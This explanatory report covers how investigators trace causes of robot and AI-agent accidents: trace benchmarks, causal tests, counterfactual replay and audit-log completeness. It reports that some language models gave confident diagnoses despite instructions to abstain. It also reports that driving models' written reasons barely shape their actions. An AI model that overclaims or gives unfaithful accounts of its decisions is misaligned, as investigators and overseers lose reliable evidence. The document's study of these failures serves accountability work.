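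The investigators in the trial also found the muscle-sensor data hard to understand and had no exoskeleton expert on their team. They said software for plotting or replaying the data would have helped.

### Do such records contain enough to find the fault?

Reviewers who examine the same robot records separately can reach similar conclusions. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three people who did not know how the system was configured reviewed 30 failed robot episodes, comparing the expected result of each step with the recorded state. Their majority verdict matched the original label in 27 episodes. Most of the remaining disagreements were between closely related faults, such as placing an object incorrectly and failing to grasp or carry it. The labels could still be wrong even where reviewers agreed, because a misleading record could lead them all to the same mistake.

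*TelemetrySuffBench* can measure accuracy because its researchers planted the faults. It covers only software agents. In each of its 312 artificial traces, an agent has to update one record in a system for tickets, documents or orders. Of these traces, 96 have no fault and 216 have one. The faulty traces come in pairs. Both traces in a pair end in the same wrong update, but the fault starts at a different component in each. Five language models had to detect whether something had gone wrong and identify the step that introduced the fault.

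All five models detected almost every failure. With the full trace, they identified the correct step in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of cases. With only the generic fields that map directly to the OpenTelemetry standard, detection remained almost perfect, but no model identified the correct step in more than 0.5 percent of cases. The models almost always selected the final wrong update instead. OpenTelemetry lets developers add their own fields, so this result applies only to the generic ones.

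The researchers also sorted the trace contents into seven groups and removed one group at a time or kept only a few. The table covers 144 of the faulty traces, so the range for the full trace differs slightly.

| What the models could see | Correct step identified, range across five models |
|---|---|
| Full trace | 40.3–100% |
| Without the component's decision, meaning the reference it selected | 0% |
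| Without the information that ties references to records | 9.0–66.0% |
| Without parent links and other links between steps | 56.2–100% |
| Without inputs, outputs and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
| Only identities, decisions, reference information and the final check's values | 86.1–100% |
| The same selection without identities | 5.6–61.8% |

The zero partly results from how the researchers built the traces. Without the decision, both traces in a pair look identical, so a model that gives the same answer to both can be right about only one, which limits its accuracy to 50 percent. The models scored zero because they nearly always chose the later step where the software used the wrong reference. The researchers found a similar drop, from 92 percent to zero, in a small test of one model with a different kind of fault.

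Removing the links between steps did much less damage, but each trace contained a single task with its steps numbered in order, so the models could often do without the links. Investigators could not rely on step order alone if a robot served several requests at once. The results also suggest that investigators need records with meaningful content as well as links between them. If the aisle 7 records had contained only identifiers and times, the investigators could have followed them to the map but not learned that it showed a clear aisle.

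The researchers also gave the models pairs of traces with different origins but identical visible contents. As with the missing maps in aisle 7, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. No model named a single origin when the traces contained little information, but when they contained more, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time, despite instructions to abstain. Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5 percent of cases. Telling the models to rule out alternatives first reduced Claude Opus 5's rate to zero but made no difference to the other two. An investigator who gave the aisle 7 records to one of these models might therefore get a confident diagnosis of a stall.

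Natural failures were much harder to diagnose. Even with the full contents, the five models found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 percent of 218 traces of software agents that had failed without planted faults.

### Records from simulated robots

In *DeepInsight*, from the robotics division of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, an investigator can follow parent links from a humanoid robot's loss of balance back to the language-model call behind its plan. Each event also has a position in the conversation, the task and the physics simulation, so one trace can include both slow language-model exchanges and rapid control steps.

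XPENG's engineers tested the whole system in 96 simulated episodes. The robot had to find a visitor in a showroom, greet them, go to the car they asked about and present it. It completed the task in 58 episodes. An automated judge used the traces to assign each of the 38 failures to one main source:

| Main source of failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Navigation, including finding the visitor or car | 16 |
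| Handoff between layers | 11 |
| Language understanding and task planning | 7 |
| Physical control and safety | 4 |

Handoff failures are hard to see in separate logs. In three episodes, the navigation software reported success even though the robot's position, its view or the information it passed on did not meet the next step's requirements. The engineers checked only some of the judge's labels by hand and did not introduce the faults themselves, so the counts do not measure how often the trace led to the fault's true origin.

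Temel's framework, TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), puts more of the explanation into the record itself. For each decision, the software records the objects it detected and the sensor data behind them, what it inferred, the action it chose and the alternatives. It also records its reason for the choice and the conditions under which it would have acted differently. In one example, a simulated robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The record shows that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away.

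Temel tested the framework on 500 decisions, made at ten per second, in a simulated 50 by 30 metre warehouse. The scenarios included a clear path, pedestrians and an approaching forklift. By Temel's own measures, the framework scored 98.6 percent for linking decisions to sensor evidence, 99.0 percent for continuity of the records and 98.1 percent for whether an engineer could reconstruct the decisions. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason.

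The last figure does not match the paper's count of 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would leave 95.4 percent reconstructable. That is close to what the simulation should produce, because Temel programmed it to cut off the reason in 2 percent of cases and to fail to generate the alternative conditions in 2.5 percent. The scores therefore largely reflect the failure rates he chose. He also estimated the results for competing methods without running them, and no investigators tried to use the records.

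The decision in aisle 7 would also get a perfect score on these measures. The drive computer could have logged that it chose 1.2 m/s over stopping because map version 212 showed a clear aisle, and linked the map to a genuine lidar scan. An investigator would then have a complete record of that decision but still not know what had happened to the missing maps.

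## Does a connected trace show what caused the accident?

A connected trace shows that one event came before another and that information passed between them. To call the earlier event a cause, an investigator also has to show that the outcome would have been different without it. No log records what would have happened otherwise, so the investigator needs an argument or an experiment to show this.

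Even when every link in a trace is correct, the trace may not show what caused the accident. Suppose a robot's software reads an empty obstacle map and sends a command to drive at 1.2 m/s, and the robot hits somebody. The timestamps give the order of these events, and a span link shows that the map was an input to the command. But if the software treats a missing map as an empty one, it would have sent the same command without the map, so the map made no difference.

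A trace can also lack a link between two events when one did influence the other. If one robot parks across an aisle and another drives round it and hits a worker, their traces aren't linked, because the robots exchanged no messages. The order of events alone is even weaker evidence. Ladkin and Loer, in *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*, call it a hint towards causality. Investigators can use it mainly to rule out possible causes, because a cause cannot come after its effect.

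### The but-for test

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the event in question. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are lawsuits over harm.

The test counts many events as causes. Without the supervisor's request, the robot in aisle 7 would have stayed where it was, so the request passes, however harmless it was. The test can also reject events that mattered. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. If the forest burns only when both are present, each passes the test. If both are present but either would have been enough, neither passes, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. Likewise, if dust covers a robot's camera and its brake has lost power,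 and either fault alone would lead to the collision, neither fault passes.

In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test, although most people would call it the cause.

Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. Variables describe the events, and equations give the way each variable depends on the others. In the 2015 version, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

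1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′ that would have prevented the outcome, if some set of other variables W (which may be empty) had kept the values w that they actually had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] makes the outcome false.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the other two conditions. This keeps "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

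For the bottle, the model must include a variable for each rock that records whether it hit. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause. When either the lightning or the match would have been enough to burn the forest, only removing both prevents the fire. The two together are then the cause, and each is part of it. The same applies to the dust and the brake.

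A trace can supply the facts that the definition keeps fixed. Suppose a supervisor and a safety layer both order a robot to stop, a tenth of a second apart, and the sudden stop throws its load onto someone. Without the supervisor's order, the load would have fallen anyway. To decide which order was the cause, an investigator has to know which one the motor controller carried out. The investigator could find this out if the controller stored the identifier of each command it executed.

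Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. A model with only the two throws and the bottle doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern's models also exclude feedback, so a control loop would need a separate set of variables for each cycle. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) develops twelve definitions. An accident report that calls something a cause should therefore list the variables and dependencies on which that conclusion rests.

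### Why-Because Analysis

Why-Because Analysis, developed mainly by Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University, builds its graph by applying the but-for test to one pair of facts at a time. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* works through an accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed fast in a thunderstorm. The pilots could not activate any of the brakes for nine seconds after touchdown, and the wheel brakes took another four seconds to become effective. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, went over an earth bank and burned. The first officer and a passenger died.

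Analysts first list the facts that may have mattered and decide which of them make up the accident, here the two deaths and the damage to the aircraft. For each candidate cause, they ask whether the effect would still have occurred if the candidate had not happened and everything else had stayed the same. If the effect would not have occurred, the candidate is a necessary causal factor. They rule the candidate out if the effect would or could still have occurred. They draw an arrow from each necessary factor to its effect, then test the causes of that factor in the same way. In this accident, they keep two such arrows because the pilot would not have struck the cockpit interior if the aircraft had missed the bank, and he could presumably have left the aircraft as his colleague did if he had not struck it.

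Some questions had no clear answer. The fire damaged the aircraft, but the impact would have damaged it without a fire, so the fire fails the counterfactual test. The analysis still counts the fire as a factor because a burning aircraft is, by definition, suffering damage. The passenger died of carbon monoxide poisoning, unconscious in his seat. An analyst can imagine the cabin without the gas only by also imagining a smaller fire, a gentler impact and a slower approach, which leaves little of the real accident. The analysis treats this test as indeterminate and relies on the pathologist instead.

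People investigating robot accidents will face the same difficulty. To work out what would have happened if the model had recognised the worker, they may have to imagine a differently trained model. With that model, the robot might have driven differently all morning and never entered the aisle.

A graph can pass every but-for test and still omit a factor. In *Why-Because Analysis*, Sanders describes a second test to catch this, in which the analyst checks whether the effect must occur if all the listed causes are present. If it need not occur, a factor is missing. RVS, the Bielefeld group behind the method, also offers a formal proof procedure, though most users do not feel they need it.

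*Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) describes the claim that different groups using the method will reach more or less the same causal conclusions, apart from differences in how they interpret the list of facts. It proposes ways to compare graphs so that others can check this claim. The exception matters a lot for robots, because the trace may supply most of the list, and a fact that nobody lists cannot appear in the graph.

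Ladkin and Loer have used the method to identify causal factors that official findings left out. For the Warsaw accident, they included the position of the earth bank and the runway surface, which the official report described but did not name as causes. For the 1979 crash of a DC-10 at Chicago, they added a failed warning system for the wing slats and the crew's inability to see the wing from the cockpit. *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents* says that an omission from the official probable cause affected public discussion of the Chicago crash.

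### Replaying software with one step changed

Analysts can only reason about how the Warsaw landing might have gone differently, but they can rerun software. In counterfactual replay, they rerun a recorded sequence with one step changed to see whether the outcome changes. The result depends on how the replay treats the steps after the change, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows for AI agents that make a series of partly random choices.

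Mahale repeats one step's random choice many times, averages the outcomes and subtracts the outcome of the original run. He defines three measures, which differ only in the later steps:

- In the marginal total effect, later steps decide again with new random numbers.
- In the common-random-numbers total effect, later steps decide again with the random numbers recorded in the original run.
- In the direct effect, later steps repeat their recorded actions.

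He tests them on a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

```
step 0   coin toss, never used
step 1   coin toss: the retrieval
step 2   coin toss, never used
step 3   tool call: copies step 1 if random number u is below 0.9,
         otherwise does the opposite
outcome  0.5 × step 1 + 0.5 × step 3
```

In the recorded run, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, u was 0.770, and the outcome was 1. The retrieval is the decisive step because it affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call.

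| Step | Total effect, new randomness | Total effect, recorded randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, never used | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, never used | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the replay draws new random numbers, the useless step 0 gets the same score as the decisive retrieval. Changing step 0 has no effect itself, but the replay tosses the retrieval's coin again, which lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more replays would not distinguish them. When the replay uses the recorded random numbers, the retrieval's coin lands as it did before, and step 0 scores zero.

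That measure also fails, on about one run in ten. Suppose u had been 0.95, so that the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval. Whether the retrieval is 1 or 0, the tool call then takes the other value and the outcome is 0.5. The decisive step scores zero, the same as steps that nothing uses, although its direct effect is still 0.25 in size. In 20,000 simulated runs, u was in the range that causes this reversal 9.74 percent of the time. The effects cancel exactly only because the two paths have equal weight, and the zeros disappeared at the five other weightings Mahale tried. He kept the equal weights as the worst case for his own measure.

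A zero therefore does not rule out a component as a cause, and investigators usually have only one run from an accident. A component with no randomness would also score zero, however much its action mattered. For example, a motor controller that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat its recorded action at every attempt. To test such a component, an investigator would have to force a different action.

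The direct effect also has a weakness, because it may combine steps that are unlikely to occur together. In Mahale's chain, the tool call would repeat its recorded action only one time in ten after a changed retrieval. For a robot, the equivalent could be driving a new route with the old steering commands.

Investigators also need to decide which kind of cause they are looking for. Mahale's measure looks for the step with the largest effect under recorded randomness. He compared it with a rule by Jaineet Shah that looks for the last step with a measurable effect. Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs, while Mahale's measure picked the retrieval in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since Shah's rule identifies the step that made the outcome inevitable and his own measure identifies the step whose choice made the difference.

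His paper is a single-author preprint, and he tested the measures only on small chains he built himself. He designed an experiment on a working system but has not run it because he did not have access to one.

### What a replay needs from the record

From these measures Mahale derives a specification with four levels:

- **L0:** general documentation, plus logs in whatever detail the provider chooses.
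- **L1:** the record shows which steps led to a decision and in what order (requirements R1 to R4).
- **L2:** someone can re-run a step with a different action while the rest keeps its recorded randomness (R5 to R9).
- **L3:** the attribution can withstand a hostile reading. R10 to R12 cover how long the records last, who holds them and how to report uncertain results.

He wrote the requirements for software agents, so the robot examples in the table are illustrations.

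| | What the record must hold | Example for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Trace identifier, step number and the step whose output this one used | Speed command linked to a map version |
| R2 | Type of step | Model call, map lookup or movement |
| R3 | Inputs and outputs, or fingerprints of them with the contents retrievable | Camera frames and the plan |
| R4 | A fixed rule, with no AI model in it, that defines the outcome | "Bumper switch closed" |
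| R5 | The key that generated each random choice | Key for the noise that a model refines into a movement |
| R6 | Probabilities of the options at each model step | Stop 0.2, slow down 0.3, continue 0.5 |
| R7 | Versions of the model, software and hardware that ran it | Model on the robot or on a named cloud service |
| R8 | Whether repeating or undoing each tool's action is safe | Reading a map is; lowering a fork is not |
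| R9 | Outside information that a tool read, and when | Stock list as it stood at 09:14 |

Mahale says most monitoring software already reaches L1. For a robot, even L1 requires span links as well as parent links, because R1 concerns which output a step used.

The step up to L2 depends above all on R5. Many programs take random numbers from a single stream, in the order they need them. If a changed plan needs one extra random choice, every later step gets a different number than in the original run. The replay then measures the marginal effect without anyone noticing, and useless steps can again look decisive. Mahale solves this by calculating each random number from a key built from the trace identifier, the step number and the replay number. A later step then gets the same number however many choices came before it. Engineers can include this in the original design with no extra effort,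 but they cannot add it after an accident.

R6 is the most expensive requirement. Mahale expects providers to resist it, and says that without it the results would be less precise but still obtainable. No provider has tried to meet the specification, so the costs are his estimates.

### Why a physical accident is harder to replay

Once a replay of a robot's software changes a speed command, the recorded camera frames no longer show what the robot would have seen, because it would have been in a different place. After the Tempe crash, Uber's rerun could show when newer software would have begun braking, but the same recording could not show what would have happened next, since every later frame came from a car that had not braked. The people nearby might also have moved differently, and investigators can't restage an accident with the injured worker to find out.

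Even the software may produce a different output when given the same input again. Mahale cites a 2025 test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero. It produced 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged. A server handles requests in batches, and changes in its load can slightly alter the calculations. With software that prevents this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a different graphics processor or software version can still change the result.

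A robot that uses a model in the cloud is exposed to this problem. Running the model on board may avoid the changing load, but investigators would still need the same hardware and software. In either case, they should first replay the sequence more than once with nothing changed. Mahale's rule is not to count a difference as an effect if it is smaller than the variation between these replays.

### Simulating a crash with one thing changed

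Investigators need a simulator to estimate what would have happened after the first changed command. Waymo has used one to study cases where a human operator took over from its automated driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulation that uses the recorded behaviour of everyone on the road up to the takeover, then predicts what the car would have done over the next few seconds if the operator had not taken over. As the company says, this is more realistic than a wholly invented scene, but nobody can observe whether the prediction is right.

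The prediction gets less reliable the earlier the change is. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes tests that restart a simulated failure only one reaction time before it happens, which is five steps back for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and simulation steps of 0.1 seconds. An earlier restart could change the car's whole path, so the comparison would no longer be about the same failure. The method can therefore show whether a better last-moment decision would have helped, but not whether a wrong entry in the morning's stock list caused an afternoon collision.

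*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a counterfactual simulation for scenarios derived from crashes. The simulator places the other vehicle on its path while the automated car drives from a planned starting point and records its motion and sensor data. When the car reaches a preset state, the simulation runs forward with the car's own software in control. The method then classifies each run by how close in time the vehicles came to colliding, from a crash at zero to "risk-free" above 2.0.

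The other vehicle follows its predetermined path throughout the run. That keeps the comparison simple, but a real driver might brake or swerve when the car ahead behaves differently. The simulation may therefore show a crash that an alert driver would have avoided, or leave out a different collision that a real driver's reaction would have caused.

Many reconstructions start from a written report instead of recorded data. *CrashAgent* (2025) describes software that rebuilds crashes from NHTSA reports, including one in which a car hit a deer. The software then identifies who was responsible and generates a version in which the driver behaves differently and avoids the collision. The researchers evaluate it on these reports qualitatively, by comparing examples with the crash diagrams. A version without a collision shows that a change in behaviour would have prevented the crash in the simulator,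 but not that the driver's actual mistake caused it, because the same change might also have prevented a crash that had another cause.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) evaluates how faithful such reconstructions are. Two assessors rated simulated crashes on a four-point scale from "match" to "no match", and a visual comparison with police sketches and summaries covered the road layout, weather, vehicle positions and type of collision. The results were good, especially on roads with a regular layout. That standard is adequate for creating test scenarios, but too loose to determine whether a slightly earlier reaction would have prevented an injury. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 45 cm to stop if it brakes at 1.6 m/s², and 51 cm at 1.4 m/s². If the simulator has the floor's grip slightly wrong, that 6 cm difference can change the simulated result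 from a hit to a miss.

An investigator can vary the uncertain values in the simulation and report how often the harm still occurs, as Volvo did with the pedestrian's movement at Tempe. This is more informative than a single run in which the harm doesn't occur.

### Are a model's recorded reasons evidence?

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path for the car. Recent experiments suggest that this written reasoning may have little influence on the car's movement, so a record such as "slowing for a pedestrian" may not show why the car slowed.

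Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a set of about 50,000 driving examples and trained several versions of driving models, withholding different information from each. Planning scores fell sharply without the text describing the car's speed, past movement and route, but barely changed without the written reasoning. A version given only that text, without images or reasoning, planned at least as well as the full version. The researchers suggest that such models use the car's recent motion as a shortcut and that the reasoning is a by-product.

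These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they cannot show whether a particular model's path depended on what it had just written. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in four driving models by keeping the scene the same, editing the model's reasoning and letting it produce a new path. One edit replaced an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way was clear.

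A model might react to any change in wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

Changing the meaning of the model's reasoning moved the path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. In a second experiment, the researchers edited the image to remove the object that the model had named as its reason, then had the model generate new reasoning and a new path. They conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. However, blanking out the cameras is a drastic change, so a comparatively small effect could still matter when a car passes close to somebody.

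An investigator should therefore treat a recorded reason as a lead to test. With the camera frames, the model version and the random values from the accident, an engineer could run both of Manalu and colleagues' tests on the decision in question. Neither test requires a simulator, because each concerns a single output of the model, not what happened afterwards. If the logged reason for a robot slowing down is a worker, but the model produces the same speed when the engineer edits her out of the picture, something else probably made it slow down. The engineer also has to remove traces such as shadows and reflections, which can still reveal that the worker was there. Manalu and colleagues excluded scenes where such traces remained, for example the red glow of a tail light after the car itself had been removed.

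### Causes outside the machine

Even a perfect replay tests only what the machine's record contains. It can show that a robot would have stopped if its software had rejected old maps, but not why nobody had set a maximum age for maps. The reason might be a tight deadline, a missing safety review, or an engineer's warning that a manager ignored. Investigators have to look for that reason in emails, budgets, training records and interviews.

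Such causes may be common. Ladkin and Loer cite figures that James Reason published in 1989 from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. People had made 92 percent of the errors, but operators had initiated only 8 percent of the total. Most errors began in maintenance or in poor decisions by managers and organisations. These figures come from nuclear plants decades ago, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for robots, but they are a reason not to end an investigation with the last person who instructed the machine.

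Procedures also affect which causes deserve attention. Ladkin and Loer describe an airliner that hit the ground at night, in rain, while the airport's glideslope equipment, which guides a landing aircraft's descent, was out of service. The darkness, the weather and the equipment outage all pass the but-for test. But the airline and crew knew about the outage before take-off, and the approach they chose was designed for poor visibility. Ladkin and Loer therefore give priority to what people should have done under the procedures. For a warehouse robot, the procedures might require a supervisor to clear an aisle before sending the robot in. An investigator would need to know whether supervisors had been told this and had enough time to do it.

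Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a measure that could in principle cover companies as well as components:

contribution = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

They describe it as a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly, and suggest approximating it with traces, replays and controlled removal of components. That is feasible for a supplier's map software, which an engineer can switch off or replace. It is much harder for a decision to cut operator training, because nobody has a recording of how a better-trained operator would have acted. When individual parties do not account for all the responsibility, Hu and colleagues assign the rest to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification or monitoring, but failed to. To show this, an investigator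 would need evidence of what those institutions knew and were able to do.

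## How can anyone tell whether the audit trail is complete?

Investigators can replay a decision, or test whether it caused an accident, only if the machine recorded it. A machine's audit trail is all the records that let other people check later what it did. The trail is complete if it contains every event the machine should have recorded. Gaps are easy to overlook because the entries on either side can look normal.

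### How records go missing

| Cause | Example with a warehouse robot | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| A component does not pass on the identifier | The motor controller's messages have no field for it | Wheel data that belong to no request |
| A company restarts the trace at its boundary | The landlord's lift gives the robot's call a new identifier | Two traces with no visible connection |
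| The network drops messages | The wireless link is overloaded | Scans in the recording that the robot never received, or the reverse |
| The software samples | It records one trace in a thousand | Usually nothing |
| A buffer fills up | The robot goes back to work after a minor collision | Records that begin after the collision |
| Power or the network fails | The impact breaks a battery cable | A log that ends several seconds early |
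| Something acts outside the recorded path | A technician steers from a handset plugged into the motor controller | Movement without a command |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* advises developers not to accept trace data from outside their trust boundary, because outsiders could use it to influence what the software records. The IETF's draft internet standard *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026) lists a second concern, that the identifiers make it easier to follow a request and its effects on other systems. The lift company could address both concerns by starting its own trace and storing the robot's identifier as an ordinary, unverified field. Investigators with access to both companies' logs could then join the traces.

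Robots also drop messages by design. ROS 2 has a "best-effort" setting that tries to deliver each message only once. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) recommends it where new data make the old obsolete, as with sensor readings. *Robofleet* (2021), a system for managing groups of robots, discards messages on a busy network to keep delays short. A robot that loses its connection can store messages until the connection returns. But *AFR* (2019) points out that common robot software discards the oldest message when the store is full, so a long outage leaves one long gap. *AFR* thins out the stored messages instead, which leaves many short gaps. Short gaps are easier for an investigator to bridge, unless the accident happened just before the connection returned.

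A recording can also differ from what the robot received. The standard ROS 2 recorder gets its own copy of each message, and the network can lose either copy without losing the other. *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a link drop 10 percent of its packets. The receiving program lost 9.2 percent of its messages and the recorder lost 11.1 percent, so the totals looked similar. But 91 percent of the messages that the program lost were in the recording, and an investigator would have assumed that the program had received them. The paper's own tool reads the packets on their way to the receiver, and its recordings lacked exactly the messages that the program had lost.

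The recorder's extra copies also take up bandwidth. On a nearly full gigabit link, the program received every message when nobody was recording, but lost 75.5 percent of messages when the standard recorder saved every topic. Recording over a busy network could therefore contribute to an accident.

The amount of a log lost in a power cut depends on how often the software saves it. In *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1*, Smitterberg and Chen (2026) describe a four-legged robot's logger, which saves to disk about every 10 seconds. The logger runs on a separate laptop, but if one on board a robot saved at the same interval, a crash that cut the power could erase the record of the moments just before impact. The prototype in *Traceable World State* does not yet handle recovery when the software stops partway through writing an entry.

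Logs can lose entries in normal operation too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a log silently lost 9.66 percent of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32 percent when eight did. A robot's planner, safety layer and motor software could lose records the same way if they shared a log file.

### Why sampling does not suit accidents

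Web services that record only a sample of their traces often use head sampling, deciding whether to record each request when it arrives, before anything has gone wrong. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tracing program Jaeger keeps 0.1 percent of traces by default, and that some services keep as few as 0.001 percent. That is enough to monitor performance. At 0.1 percent, a service with a million requests a day would still have 1,000 traces for working out its typical delays.

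At a sampling rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of having the trace for a robot accident is one in a thousand. If two robots serving different requests got in each other's way, and the software sampled the requests independently, the chance of having both traces would be one in a million. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* acknowledges that head sampling cannot guarantee a record of every trace that contains an error.

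With tail sampling, the software collects the data before deciding which traces to keep, so it can select those with errors. But every component has to send all its data, and Zhang and colleagues say these systems typically wait only 10 seconds for a trace to arrive. The inspection of the office storage area took more than four minutes. A tail sampler might have discarded the start of a trace that long before any collision. Selecting traces with errors would also miss silent failures, which produce no error message.

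Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* says that OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default. It suggests that most applications start by keeping a fixed percentage, and its example keeps 10 percent. A robot maker that copied this example would lose nine traces in ten, so investigators should ask for the sampling setting before they draw conclusions from a missing trace.

### Keeping the minutes before an event

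Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Hindsight, records everything locally and collects only what turns out to matter. Each computer writes all its trace data to a limited area of memory, overwriting data from the least recently seen requests first. When a program detects a symptom such as an error or an unusual delay, it fires a trigger. Hindsight must then find the other computers that handled the request and collect their parts of the trace before they are overwritten. It finds them by following "breadcrumbs", notes left along the way about where the request has been.

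A robot could use a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest entries, as the ethical black box does. Bumper contact, an emergency stop, hard braking or a supervisor's order to stop would trigger the software to save the buffer. Hindsight can also save the traces of requests that shared a queue with a faulty one. In a warehouse, a collision could make nearby robots save their buffers too, including the robot that had parked across the aisle. Hindsight keeps its buffer only in memory, but a robot should not, because the impact may cut the power and erase the buffer.

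Cameras and lidars take up almost all the storage. Yu and colleagues' largest test workload, which imitates a self-driving vehicle, gives message sizes and rates from which to calculate a budget:

| Data | Size × messages per second | Rate | Per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front lidar | 2.72 MB × 20 | 54.4 MB/s | 4.70 TB |
| Rear lidar | 644 kB × 20 | 12.9 MB/s | 1.11 TB |
| Four cameras, compressed | 4 × 150 kB × 30 | 18.0 MB/s | 1.56 TB |
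| Depth camera | 600 kB × 30 | 18.0 MB/s | 1.56 TB |
| Motion sensor | 320 bytes × 200 | 64 kB/s | 5.5 GB |
| Speed commands | 72 bytes × 20 | 1.4 kB/s | 0.1 GB |
| Total | | 103.3 MB/s | 8.93 TB |

At that rate, 30 days of continuous operation would produce 268 TB. Suppose the robot instead keeps the lidar and camera data in a ten-minute ring buffer, which takes 62 GB. Each trigger saves the 60 seconds before the event and the 30 seconds after it, or 9.3 GB. With 20 triggers a day, this comes to 5.6 TB in 30 days. The robot also keeps all its motion data, commands and spans for the 30 days. If it writes 100 spans a second at 500 bytes each, these records add about 10 GB a day, or 0.3 TB in 30 days. The total is about 5.9 TB, roughly 2 percent of the 268 TB.

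Many warehouse robots carry fewer sensors than this and would need less. The number of triggers is also a guess, and a sensitive trigger such as hard braking might fire far more often. If a collision doesn't set off a trigger, the robot will overwrite the camera images after ten minutes but keep the commands, and the request that led to them, for 30 days.

Storage also has to be fast enough to save messages as they arrive. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the memory card of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, could not keep up with data arriving at about 33 MB/s. The unsaved messages piled up in RAM, where a power cut would have erased them. The robot in the table produces data three times as fast.

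### Why an unaltered log may still be incomplete

An operator may try to prove that a log is reliable by showing that it is signed and has a hash chain, in which each record holds a fingerprint of the one before. These methods protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but they do not show that the software recorded everything it did.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what an auditor would need in order to check completeness. Before reading any records, the auditor settles which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records will decide the matter and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. There are three possible verdicts:

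- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action, and every action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

A warehouse operator might claim that whenever robot 12 entered aisle 7 in March, a supervisor had cleared the aisle first. The robot logs its own movements, and a separate system stores the clearances. The building's owner runs a sensor at the aisle's only entrance, which logs every entry. If the clearance log is complete, a single entry without a clearance contradicts the claim. If the operator has lost the clearances for the hour when an entry occurred, the auditor can't determine whether that entry contradicts the claim, because a supervisor may have cleared the aisle. To support the claim, the auditor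 has to match every entry logged by the sensor with a clearance.

Without the sensor, the auditor could never find the claim "supported". Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the robot enters the aisle 40 times, always with a clearance. In the other, it also enters a 41st time without one, and its software does not log that entry. The robot's log is identical in both histories, so any rule that relies on it must give the same verdict in both. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signatures and hash chains make no difference, because the software signs and chains the same 40 records in both. Even a checkpoint, a signed fingerprint of the log that another party holds, covers only the records the software submitted.

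The proof assumes that the operator may leave actions out but never invents any, and that the independent record is accurate. It shows that an independent record is necessary, but not that any particular one is good enough. For example, the sensor would miss a robot that entered from the far end of the aisle. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, and their email case is hypothetical.

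### A test with 28 false records

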